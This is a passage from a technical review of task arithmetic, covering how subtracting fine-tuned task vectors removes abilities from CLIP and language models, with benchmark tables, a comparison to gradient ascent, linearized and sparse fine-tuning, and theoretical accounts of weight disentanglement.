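Ilharco and colleagues tested the second operation, pushing a base model past its starting point, on CLIP and the eight image tasks described earlier. For each task they went through four steps:

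1. Fine-tune a copy of CLIP on the task and subtract the base weights to get τ.
2. Compute θ_pre − λτ for values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.
3. Measure each edited model's accuracy on ImageNet, the control task.
4. Keep the largest λ at which the model retains at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy.

ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP models, starts at 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the rule allows a fall to 71.7%. The rule keeps the ImageNet loss small by design, so the experiment's result is how far accuracy on the target task falls within that limit.

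| Average accuracy (%) | Base model | Fine-tuned | Task vector subtracted | Random vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, target tasks | 48.3 | 90.2 | 24.0 | 45.7 | 2.7 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 63.4 | 48.2 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 0.3 |
| ViT-B/16, target tasks | 55.2 | 92.5 | 21.3 | 53.1 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 68.3 | 58.3 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14, target tasks | 64.8 | 94.0 | 19.0 | 60.9 | 3.9 |
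| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 16.3 |

On ViT-L/14, subtraction lowered average target accuracy from 64.8% to 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. The drop in target accuracy grew with model size, from 24.3 points on ViT-B/32 to 33.9 on ViT-B/16 and 45.8 on ViT-L/14.

The result has held up in a second set of runs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, repeated the benchmark under the same rule and brought ViT-L/14 from 64.4% to 18.0%, with ImageNet at 72.5%. (Linearized fine-tuning, which they propose, took the target down to 7.9%.)

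### Is it the direction or just the size of the change?

Any large enough change to the weights can damage a model, so Ilharco and colleagues used a random vector to test whether the task vector does more than that. They drew the random vector's entries from a normal distribution and rescaled them so that it changed each layer by the same magnitude as the task vector did.

On ViT-L/14, the random vector and the task vector both left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9%, but the random vector lowered target accuracy by 3.9 points and the task vector lowered it by 45.8. As λ grows, the task vector at first lowers target accuracy faster than ImageNet accuracy, so there is a range of λ in which the model is bad at the target task but still good at ImageNet, the control. The random vector has no such range because it lowers both accuracies more or less together.

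So the direction clearly matters, but this comparison doesn't show that the damage stays within the target task, because almost any random direction is unrelated to everything the model does. A stricter test would subtract the vector for car models and measure accuracy on digits or textures. The published results use only ImageNet as a control.

### A single control task can miss the damage

Park and Cho used two control tasks when they compared plain weight subtraction with their own method. The second was CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday categories. They tested four image-text models on the same eight target tasks and fixed λ at 1 instead of applying the 95% rule.

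| Average accuracy (%) | Target | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 58.3 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| Task vector subtracted | 28.2 | 70.0 | 63.5 |
| Last-layer edit | 22.1 | 67.3 | 74.3 |

Plain subtraction kept 98% of ImageNet accuracy, which would pass the 95% rule, but only 83% of CIFAR-100 accuracy. The choice of control dataset also changes which method looks better. Plain subtraction loses less accuracy than the last-layer edit on ImageNet, but about five times as much on CIFAR-100. Park and Cho don't explain the CIFAR-100 loss. It may occur because CIFAR-100's tiny, blurry pictures resemble the digits and traffic signs among the target tasks more than ImageNet's photographs do.

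Anyone using the 95% rule should therefore include several control tasks, including some similar to the target. Subtraction is most likely to damage those similar tasks, and ImageNet accuracy alone does not show that damage.

### The spread behind the average

The average of 19.0% covers very different outcomes. These are the figures for ViT-L/14.

| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned | Task vector subtracted | ImageNet afterwards |
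|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.4 | 99.8 | 2.69 | 74.9 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50.6 | 99.3 | 6.45 | 72.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.6 | 98.0 | 6.71 | 72.7 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 60.2 | 99.2 | 7.33 | 73.3 |
| Satellite images (RESISC45) | 71.0 | 96.9 | 19.7 | 72.9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 55.4 | 83.7 | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| Car models (Cars) | 77.8 | 92.8 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
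| Scenes (SUN397) | 68.3 | 82.4 | 50.8 | 72.6 |

On scenes, the edited model still gets half the images right. Guessing among 397 categories would give about 0.3%, so most of the ability remains. Its 32% accuracy on car models is also far above guessing among 196 categories. For someone who needed either ability removed, the edit failed, even though the average that includes both results looks like a success.

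For digits, ImageNet accuracy ended 3.2 points above the floor of 71.7%, a wider margin than for any other task. The search probably reached its upper limit of λ = 1 before accuracy fell to the floor.

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that subtraction works worst on scenes and cars, the two tasks whose images most resemble ImageNet's. If the target and control share content, the 95% rule could stop the edit early to protect it. To test this, they removed wheeled vehicles from the control when the target was cars, and structures and geological formations when it was scenes. Accuracy on cars stayed at 32.0% and accuracy on scenes fell only from 50.8% to 48.1%, so shared categories explain very little of the difference.

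### What an accuracy of 2.69% on digits means

The edited model's accuracy of 2.69% is much lower than guessing would give. Random guesses among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, and always giving the same answer would score at least about 9%, the share of the rarest digit in MNIST's test set. With 10,000 test images, chance moves a guessing model's score by only about 0.3 points. To score this low, the edited model must still distinguish at least some digits and give wrong answers more often because of it.

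This is an inference from the accuracy table that Ilharco and colleagues don't draw. But a model could score this low without recognising all ten digits. One that answered "8" to every 1, 4 and 7, and "1" to everything else, would score zero while separating the digits into only two groups. At the other extreme, the model might give each digit its own wrong label, and renaming the labels would then restore nearly all the accuracy. A table of which digits the model confuses with which would distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't include one.

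The same argument doesn't work for house numbers, where the edited model scored 6.71%. Digits are unevenly distributed in that dataset, and a model that always answered with the same rare digit would score between 6% and 7%. The argument also doesn't apply to the smaller CLIP models, which scored 9.55% and 16.7% on MNIST after subtraction.

A score below chance is a poor result if the aim is to remove knowledge from a model. A model that had never learned the digits would score about 10%, so anyone with a few labelled digits could tell the two apart. Low accuracy therefore does not prove that the information is gone, and whether further training would bring the ability back is a separate question.

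### When fine-tuning gains little

Ilharco and colleagues report that subtraction lowers accuracy more on tasks where fine-tuning had raised it more. They suspect that when the gain is small, the task vector doesn't point clearly toward better accuracy, so reversing it doesn't point clearly toward worse accuracy. Cars and scenes fit this pattern, with the two smallest gains from fine-tuning ViT-L/14 (15.0 and 14.1 points).

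Across the eight tasks in the table above, the correlation between the points gained by fine-tuning and the points lost by subtraction is only about 0.25, partly because a task can't lose more points than it started with. When the loss is measured as a share of the base model's accuracy, the correlation rises to about 0.67, which is still weak support with eight tasks. Between models, the relationship is reversed. The average gain from fine-tuning was 41.9 points on ViT-B/32 and 29.2 on ViT-L/14, but subtraction removed nearly twice as much from ViT-L/14. A small gain on a task suggests that subtraction may fail there, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a given model will lose.

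Ilharco and colleagues conclude from this that subtraction is limited when a model already shows a behaviour strongly, because fine-tuning can't strengthen the behaviour much and so leaves little to subtract. Such behaviours are often the ones people most want to remove. High accuracy in the base model doesn't by itself prevent subtraction from working, though. The base model was about as accurate on digits as on cars, and subtraction removed nearly all its accuracy on digits but left 32% on cars.

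Ilharco and colleagues also ran two tests closer to the uses they had in mind, which were stopping an image classifier from reading personal information or recognising faces. In the first, they wrote mismatched category names over photographs and fine-tuned CLIP to report the written word instead of the scene. Subtracting the resulting task vector greatly reduced the ability to read, with little change on ImageNet, especially in the larger models. In the second, they fine-tuned on close to a million pictures of about a thousand celebrities. Subtraction made the models worse at naming people, but the effect was smaller than for reading text. One explanation they offer is that the fine-tuning had brought only small gains.

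The method did worse on faces than on handwritten digits, although the need for reliable removal is clearer for faces.

### Gradient ascent, at full strength and in part

Gradient ascent trains the base model directly to do worse, without first training a better model. For an image x with the correct label y, it raises the loss −log f(x)_y, which ordinary fine-tuning lowers. Here f(x)_y is the probability the model gives to y. Ilharco and colleagues kept all other settings the same, including the 2,000 steps.

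Gradient ascent reduced target accuracy to between 2% and 4%, but ruined the models. ViT-B/32 scored 0.25% on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 categories gives 0.1%. This isn't surprising when the training settings are unchanged. In ordinary training, the gradients shrink as the model becomes confident and correct, so the weights change more slowly. Gradient ascent raises the loss, which has no upper limit, so nothing similar slows the changes.

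The comparison is also lopsided. Subtraction had a coefficient that the researchers adjusted to protect ImageNet, while gradient ascent ran at full strength with no adjustment. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues give it the same freedom. They take the model after gradient ascent, θ_asc, and move only part of the way towards it from the base model:

θ_new = θ_pre + λ(θ_asc − θ_pre)

These models kept much more of their ImageNet accuracy, and the trade-off between forgetting and damage was better than with subtraction. This weakens the paper's main claim for subtraction, that it is the most effective of the strategies tested. Subtraction beats gradient ascent run to the end, but not gradient ascent with a tuned coefficient, which they recommend for behaviours that a model already shows strongly.

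A short calculation suggests why. Take two steps of plain gradient descent from the base model on the same data, with gradient g at the start and H describing how it varies with the weights. By the same expansion as before, reversing the resulting task vector gives

−τ ≈ 2ηg − η²Hg

Two steps of gradient ascent instead give

θ_asc − θ_pre ≈ 2ηg + η²Hg

The first terms are equal, so subtraction and gradient ascent make the same edit for a single tiny step. The second terms differ because gradient ascent recomputes the slope in the region where the edited model ends up, while subtraction uses slopes from the opposite side of the base model, where the model is getting better at the task. If fine-tuning soon brings the loss close to zero, those slopes shrink quickly and provide little information about how to make the model worse. Real training uses AdamW and thousands of steps, so this argument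 explains the tendency but does not prove it.

Subtraction still has one practical advantage over gradient ascent, because it can use any published fine-tuned model, whereas gradient ascent needs a new training run on the target data.

### Estimating one part of joint training

Removing part of what a model learned jointly has to meet a stricter standard, because the result should match a model retrained without that part. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) measured how close plain subtraction comes. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on all the classes of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on the classes to be forgotten and subtracted the resulting vector. The figures below are for models that started from pre-trained weights. The CIFAR-100 results are averages over three requests, each to forget a group of five classes. The Tiny ImageNet request covered ten classes of dogs and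 cats.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, forget set | CIFAR-100, test | Tiny ImageNet, forget set | Tiny ImageNet, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 2.3 | 72.8 | 0.3 | 62.6 |
| Estimated part subtracted | 0.1 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 73.6 |

Plain subtraction made the models forget almost completely, but left test accuracy 8 to 12 points below that of retraining. Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to overlap, since a vector trained on pictures of trees also changes weights that the model uses for other classes. Their own method subtracts only part of the model's total change. In each layer, it selects the part that responds to the forget set, penalising any response to the retain set. This requires sample data from both sets. The last row shows the method's best variant for each dataset.

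In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) applied subtraction to models trained on partly wrong data, when the original data is no longer available. They treat the total change as the sum of a clean part and a corrupted part, which the expansion above shows is only an approximation. To estimate the corrupted part, they fine-tune the faulty model on a small set of new images with the same kind of wrong labels. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting change from the faulty model. Geometrically, this moves the faulty model in the direction opposite to that fine-tuning, just as ordinary subtraction moves a base model.

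In one test, 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, were wrong. CLIP trained on these labels reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for CLIP trained only on the correctly labelled images. Subtraction raised the accuracy from 51.9% to 91.8%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 52.0%. Subtraction helped much less for a network without pre-training. With 40% of the labels wrong, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 60.0% to 65.8%, while training on correct labels would have given 87.4%.

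Correct labels are more useful than subtraction when people can get them. Fine-tuning the faulty CLIP model on the same small set of images with correct labels gave 94.2% accuracy. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring labelling errors, subtraction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, and fine-tuning on correct labels raised it to 71.6%. But fine-tuning on correct data didn't remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training data. Subtraction nearly eliminated the backdoor tested, in which a white patch in the corner of an image made the model answer with the attacker's chosen category. Mozafari and colleagues chose the smallest coefficient that brought the trigger's success rate on their own images down to 1%. The 95% rule instead sets a limit on damage and maximizes forgetting within it.

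Estimating the unwanted part works only if the unwanted examples have something in common. Tang and colleagues also tried to remove half the training images of each tree class while keeping the other half. A model retrained on the remaining images would still recognise those trees. Their edit lowered accuracy on both halves alike, because it removed the concept of the class rather than the influence of particular images. When they tried to remove randomly chosen images, which share no concept, the edit changed almost nothing.

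## Why weight arithmetic works, and when it should fail

The design of a neural network doesn't guarantee that adding two weight changes adds their effects. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by two weights in turn outputs w_1w_2x. With both weights at 1, the output is x. Raising either weight alone by 0.5 gives 1.5x, so raising both would give 2x if the effects added. Instead it gives 2.25x, because the changes also multiply each other. With changes of 0.1, the extra 0.25x shrinks to 0.01x. A theory of task arithmetic has to explain why such interactions stay small or harmless in networks with dozens of layers.

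### The linear-regime hypothesis

The first explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the interactions hardly matter. Close to the base model, the output would then be nearly a straight-line function of the weights:

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ·∇f(x; θ_pre)

Here f(x; θ) is the output for input x, and ∇f lists how fast that output changes with each weight. If this approximation held exactly, adding two task vectors would change the output by the sum of their separate changes, and subtracting a vector would reverse its change. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this hypothesis, which they attribute to Wortsman and colleagues, on CLIP.

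They put ordinary task vectors into the right-hand side of the formula. If fine-tuning stays in the linear regime, this approximation should classify images about as well as the fine-tuned network does. It did much worse on single tasks at all three model sizes. But the non-linear part of the network might help a single fine-tuned model and still play no role when vectors are combined, so they also added all eight vectors inside the approximation, with a scaling coefficient tuned for it. ViT-B/32 averaged 57.1% this way, compared with 71.4% for ordinary addition, and the two larger models each lost about 10 points. Addition therefore depends on the non-linear part too, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why it works.

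But the approximation was better at keeping tasks apart. Its normalized accuracy on ViT-B/32 was 81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network. Subtracting vectors under the 95% rule reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 14.8% with the approximation and 24.0% with the ordinary network, while accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same for both.

### Weight disentanglement

Task vectors could interfere with each other even if the network were linear in its weights. Suppose the vector for digits raises the score for "7" by 3 on a picture of a seven, and the vector for house numbers raises the score for "1" by 4 on the same picture. A linear model adds both changes and answers "1". Whether or not the network is linear, addition requires each vector to leave the network's outputs on the other tasks' inputs unchanged.

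Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement, and it applies to tasks whose inputs don't overlap. For an input from task t, the model with all the vectors added must give the same output as the base model with only task t's vector added. For an input from none of the tasks, it must give the base model's output.

Real models satisfy this only roughly, and the disentanglement error ξ measures how far two tasks are from it. With scaling coefficients α_1 and α_2 for the two vectors,

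ξ(α_1, α_2) = Σ_t E_t [ dist( f(x; θ_pre + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ_pre + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2) ) ]

where E_t is the average over task t's inputs, and dist is 1 if the two models choose different categories and 0 if they agree. Say the tasks are digits and textures. If adding the texture vector changes the answer on 8% of the digit images, and adding the digit vector changes it on 15% of the texture images, then ξ = 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23. The maximum is 2.

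The measure also covers side effects of subtraction. With α_1 = −0.4 and α_2 = 0, the digit term is zero because it compares two identical models. The remaining term is the share of texture images on which subtracting the digit vector changes the model's answer.

ξ is computed without correct labels, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts as an error, and a vector with no effect gets zero, the best possible score. Low error is therefore a sign that an edit stays within its own task, but not that it does anything useful there.

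Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped the error ξ for several pairs of tasks, with coefficients from −3 to 3. For ViT-B/32, the error was low in a region around the base model and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1, which fits the finding that the best λ is usually below 1. The region was wider in larger models. They also found a low-error region in T5-Base for a pair of language tasks.

The property that lets task vectors be added together seems to come from pre-training. Eight copies of ViT-B/32 fine-tuned from random weights did learn their own tasks to some extent, averaging 48.5% accuracy. But adding their eight task vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

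Pre-training might help by making different tasks depend on different combinations of weights. In a linear model, training on input a changes the output for input b in proportion to ∇f(a)·∇f(b). If satellite images and cars depend on largely different combinations of weights, this product is close to zero, and training on one barely affects the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested for this separation in ViT-B/32, using satellite images as the task and cars as the control. The patterns that the linear model used for the task were much stronger on satellite images than on cars. The separation was poor in randomly initialised networks. The researchers also prove that complete separation is sufficient for task arithmetic in a linear model, but not always necessary, because unwanted effects can also cancel.

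Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that weight disentanglement is equivalent to the property that defines successful task arithmetic, so it comes close to restating what it is meant to explain. They leave open how pre-training produces it. The concept is still useful because it can be measured and it predicts failure when two tasks depend on the same weights. The requirement of separate inputs is a bigger restriction for language models. Rudeness and politeness are both responses to the same prompts, so there is no set of "rudeness inputs" to which an edit could be limited.

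### Fine-tuning the linear approximation

If the linear approximation keeps tasks from interfering with each other but performs poorly on each one, one remedy is to train it directly. Linearized fine-tuning uses f(x; θ_pre) + (θ − θ_pre)·∇f(x; θ_pre) as the model's output during training, and gradient descent adjusts θ to make that output accurate. The resulting task vectors are fitted to the linear model rather than taken from ordinary fine-tuning. In most cases, single-task accuracy comes close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

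| Average accuracy (%) | Ordinary model | Its linear approximation | Linearized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight vectors added, ViT-B/32 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 76.5 |
| Eight vectors added, ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 81.3 |
| Eight vectors added, ViT-L/14 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 |
| Target after subtraction, ViT-B/32 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Target after subtraction, ViT-B/16 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Target after subtraction, ViT-L/14 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 7.9 |

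After subtraction, the three methods' ImageNet accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other at each model size. On ViT-B/32, for example, accuracy was 60.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.8% for linearized fine-tuning.

Much of the improvement in subtraction comes from running the model in linear form, even if it wasn't fine-tuned that way. On ViT-B/16, a linearized model using task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than one fine-tuned in linear form. For addition, fine-tuning in linear form is essential. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that the advantage of linearized fine-tuning shrinks as models grow. This trend isn't clear in the subtraction results, where the gains are 13.1, 7.9 and 10.1 points from the smallest model to the largest.

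The main drawback is that the model must be run in its linear form, because putting a linearized task vector back into the ordinary network brings back interactions that training didn't account for. For each input, users must compute both the base model's output and the rate at which that output changes along the task vector. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as long as running the ordinary network, and that training needs about twice the memory.

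The benefit of linearized fine-tuning also depends on the base model. With a vision model pre-trained on ImageNet labels instead of captions, it raised normalized accuracy after addition from 52.2% to 66.1% but lowered actual accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8%. The tasks interfered with each other less, but the linearized models were too inaccurate on the individual tasks.

### Sparse fine-tuning

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, observe that even in a linear model, one task's vector can change the outputs on another task's inputs. Preventing this requires the vector τ_t to satisfy τ_t·∇f(x; θ_pre) = 0 for every input x from the other tasks. Checking that directly would require the other tasks' data.

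Their method, TaLoS, avoids this by changing only weights that barely affect the output for any task. It estimates each weight's sensitivity from the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities, then fine-tunes only the least sensitive 1–10%. The assumption is that weights with little influence on one task have little influence on the others. To test it, Iurada and colleagues used one dataset to identify the 10% least sensitive weights, set them to zero, and found that accuracy on the other datasets hardly changed.

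The method relies on many weights that each have a slight influence, because weights with no influence at all could not learn the task. Such weights also lie in flat directions, where gradients change little during training, so the model behaves almost linearly without having to be run in linear form.

| | ViT-B/32, ordinary | ViT-B/32, linearized | ViT-B/32, TaLoS | T5-Large, ordinary | T5-Large, linearized | T5-Large, TaLoS |
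|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after addition (%) | 71.3 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 69.4 | 79.1 |
| Target after subtraction (%) | 24.0 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 37.2 |
| Seconds per training step | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.49 |
| Peak memory (GiB) | 6.5 | 10.2 | 4.7 | 30.0 | 35.1 | 12.1 |

On images, TaLoS matches linearized fine-tuning at subtraction in less than a quarter of the training time. On language tasks, no method removes much. T5-Large scores 51.7% on the target tasks before subtraction, and even TaLoS only lowers that to 37.2%. Iurada and colleagues conclude that forgetting a language task without harming the control is inherently harder. But with every method, T5-Large's control score stayed at 45.5% or above, down from 45.7%, although the 95% rule would have allowed 43.4%. Something other than damage to the control must therefore have limited the edits.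 Either the search had no larger coefficients to try, or the target scores had stopped falling, which could happen if the tasks have so few possible answers that guessing scores well.

### Distilling linearized behaviour

*Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) presents DELTA, a method that uses a linearized model only during training. DELTA trains two copies of the base model on a task at the same time, a linearized teacher and an ordinary student. The student is also trained to match the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. At each step, DELTA scales both task vectors by the same random number between 0.5 and 1 before comparing the activations, so the student learns to imitate the teacher across that range of scales.

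Both copies also pay a penalty for changing the network's behaviour on general inputs. It has the form

(θ − θ_pre)ᵀ G (θ − θ_pre)

where G estimates, from a large reference collection, how strongly each direction in weight space changes the activations. Moving along a direction that matters for many inputs is expensive, and moving along one that matters for few is cheap. The reference collection was a sample of ImageNet-21k for the image models and 100,000 web texts for T5, so nobody has to share data from the other tasks.

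| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | TaLoS | Linearized | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight vectors added, ViT-B/32 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 88.3 |
| Eight vectors added, ViT-L/14 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| Six vectors added, T5-Base | 78.2 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Target after subtraction, ViT-B/32 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Target after subtraction, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 7.1 | 11.7 |

For addition, DELTA comes close to the 92.8% average of eight separate fine-tuned models on ViT-B/32. It also makes tuning λ mostly unnecessary. At λ = 1, a plain sum of its eight vectors gives 88.3%, compared with 32.0% for ordinary vectors.

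For subtraction, DELTA only approaches the results of linearized fine-tuning. Two methods did best in the comparison, lowering target accuracy to about 3% on ViT-B/32. They keep the linear form and also penalise effects on the other tasks' inputs, using data or summary statistics from those tasks. DELTA's control scores also need caution because its reference collection, ImageNet-21k, contains the ImageNet control task. The penalty therefore directly protects the kind of image on which the test measures damage. A control task unrelated to the reference collection would be a fairer check.

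The edited model runs at normal speed, but training takes three times as long as usual and twice the memory.

Two groups report different results for TaLoS. Iurada and colleagues, who invented it, report target accuracies after subtraction of 11.0% on ViT-B/32 and 10.7% on ViT-L/14, where lower is better. Sommariva and colleagues got 18.4% and 23.0%, and their ViT-L/14 result is worse than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Iurada and colleagues tuned the share of weights to train for each task, and a difference in that setting might explain the gap. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim that sparse fine-tuning matches linearized fine-tuning at subtraction rests on one group's results.

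### Task vectors as approximate gradients

For a single full-dataset step, adding task vectors is the same as joint training, which gives a reason for addition to work, since a small enough step lowers the total loss. The comparison also shows what goes wrong later. Let g_1 and g_2 be the two tasks' gradients at the base model, and let H_1 and H_2 describe how each gradient varies with the weights. After K small steps on each task separately, the two task vectors add up to about

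−Kη(g_1 + g_2) + ½K(K−1)η²(H_1g_1 + H_2g_2)

while K steps of joint training would move the weights by about

−Kη(g_1 + g_2) + ½K(K−1)η²(H_1 + H_2)(g_1 + g_2)

The sum of task vectors lacks the terms H_1g_2 and H_2g_1, which correct each task's update for the changes made by the other. Separate fine-tuning omits these corrections because neither run includes the other's changes. The missing part grows roughly with K², while the shared first term grows only with K. This helps explain why vectors from the first pass over the data merged as well as fully trained ones in the experiments in Crisostomi's thesis *Model Merging*. Later training improves each model on its own task, but the direction it adds is increasingly specific to a model that has learned nothing else.

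Under the same single-step account, subtracting λ times the target's vector raises the target's loss by about λη‖g_t‖² and changes a control task's loss by about λη g_c·g_t, where g_t and g_c are the gradients of the target and the control. Subtraction should therefore do the most harm to control tasks whose gradients point the same way as the target's. If the base model already fits the target almost perfectly, g_t is close to zero and subtraction should have little effect at first. Both predictions hold only near the base model.

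### Cross-task linearity

Another regularity concerns activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. When the weights of two models fine-tuned on different tasks are averaged, the resulting model's activations on an input are often close to the average of the two models' activations. Researchers call this cross-task linearity. Unlike the linear-regime hypothesis, it doesn't require the straight-line formula at the base model to predict each fine-tuned model well.

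A second-order expansion around the midpoint shows when it should hold. The average of the two activations differs from the activation at the average weights by about

⅛ (τ_1 − τ_2)ᵀ H_a (τ_1 − τ_2)

where H_a describes how the activation curves as the weights change. The difference is small if the two models are close together, or if the activation is nearly flat along the line between them.

Sommariva and colleagues measured this difference across the eight image tasks and found it close to zero for DELTA and much larger for ordinary fine-tuning. They then trained versions of DELTA with one ingredient missing. Imitating the linear teacher did the most to make activations average properly, while the penalty on general inputs did the most to keep each vector's effect on its own task. The version with only the penalty came closest to the full method in merged-model accuracy. So confining each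 vector's effect to its own inputs seems to matter more for addition than linearity does, as the theory of weight disentanglement predicts.

### Proofs for a one-layer transformer

Li and colleagues prove conditions under which task arithmetic works without assuming that the network is linear, but in a very simple setting. Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, and fine-tuning starts from random weights. Each task has one relevant pattern μ, and each token in an input is μ, its opposite −μ, or one of many irrelevant patterns. The correct answer is "yes" if μ appears more often than −μ.

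The edited model is θ_pre + τ_1 + λτ_2. The right value of λ depends on ρ, the dot product of the two tasks' patterns, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the table, β and c are small constants.

| Relation between the tasks | Both tasks work if | Task 1 works and task 2 fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (ρ > 0) | λ ≥ 1 − ρ + β | 0 ≤ λ ≤ c/2, and only if ρ < 1 − c |
| Irrelevant (ρ = 0) | λ ≥ 1 + β | λ ≤ 0 |
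| Contradictory (ρ < 0) | no suitable λ | λ is negative, but no lower than about −1/ρ² |

|λ| must also stay moderate in every case, because task 1's error can grow by |λ|β. Li and colleagues state the upper limit on λ for contradictory tasks differently in different places, so the exact range is unclear.

When two tasks are aligned, adding τ_1 also improves performance on task 2, which makes the tasks easy to combine but hard to separate. The theorem gives no negative λ that removes one task and keeps the other.

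Li and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a vision transformer that classifies coloured digits as odd or even. In the aligned case, odd digits are mostly red in both datasets. In the contradictory case, they are mostly red in one and mostly green in the other. In the irrelevant case, colour helps predict whether a digit is odd or even only in the first dataset.

| Relation | Aim | Best λ | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) |
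|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | keep both | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| Aligned | remove task 2 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Irrelevant | keep both | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| Irrelevant | remove task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Contradictory | keep both | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Contradictory | remove task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The results agree with the theorem, but "removal" here means only that the edited model fails at the task. For irrelevant and moderately aligned tasks, λ = 0 is enough to make task 2 fail. The edited model is then the random starting network plus task 1, so it has never learned task 2. The theorem therefore doesn't describe how subtraction takes away something that a base model knows.

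The 5.0% in the last row is also less of a success than it appears. Guessing between odd and even would give 50%. The share of odd digits that are red falls from 95% in the first dataset to 5% in the second. A model that had learned only to read colour from the first dataset would therefore score about 5% on the second, with or without subtraction, and reversing its answers would give about 95%.

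One of their tests does start from a model that was trained on the material. They trained Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on two *Harry Potter* books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first *Harry Potter* book. A measure of overlap with the original text fell by 37% for that target book and by almost as much, 35%, for the closely related second *Harry Potter* book. It fell by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

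Another theorem covers new tasks. Suppose the known tasks' patterns are all at right angles, and γ_i is the dot product of the new task's pattern with pattern i. A weighted sum of the task vectors then succeeds on the new task if

Σλ_iγ_i ≥ 1 + c and Σλ_iγ_i² ≥ 1 + c

and no single |λ_i|β exceeds c. With only one related task and γ = 0.5, λ has to be at least 4, so weakly related tasks need large coefficients, which the last condition may rule out.

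In the experiment on this theorem, the two known tasks had estimated γ values of 0.79 and −0.64. With the best coefficients, 1.2 and −0.6, the edited model reached 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from fine-tuning on the new task, so subtracting a contradictory task helped with the target. But these values give sums of about 1.33 and 0.51, and the second is well below the theorem's threshold. Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.22 for this comparison, arguing that real classifiers may need a smaller margin. The experiment therefore supports the general idea more than the stated condition.

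They also prove that the theorems still hold when a rank-one matrix replaces each weight change, or when rows with small magnitude are removed. This offers some support for LoRA and pruning, although rank one is enough only because each task has a single pattern.

### What the theory leaves unproved about removal

Most of the theory concerns harm to other tasks. Zeng and colleagues, in their paper on task vector bases, prove a limit on how far subtraction can raise the loss on a control task. A limit of this kind follows from simple assumptions. Let τ_c be the control task's own vector, and suppose that it leads to a minimum of the control loss ℒ_c, whose curvature is nowhere greater than L. Then

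ℒ_c(θ_pre − λτ_t) − ℒ_c(θ_pre) ≤ (L/2) ‖τ_c + λτ_t‖²

The right-hand side is larger when τ_c and τ_t point in similar directions, so tasks related to the target are at greater risk. The limit is loose, because the right-hand side is still (L/2)‖τ_c‖² at λ = 0, where nothing has changed.

Showing that a model has forgotten the target task requires a lower limit on its loss on that task. An upper limit can't show this, and weight disentanglement doesn't provide a lower limit because it doesn't specify how the model behaves on the target task's inputs.

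Linear models do have such a limit. If the output is linear in the weights and training uses the ordinary classification loss, that loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards along every straight line. For the target loss ℒ_t, it follows that

ℒ_t(θ_pre − λτ) ≥ ℒ_t(θ_pre) + λ [ℒ_t(θ_pre) − ℒ_t(θ_pre + τ)]

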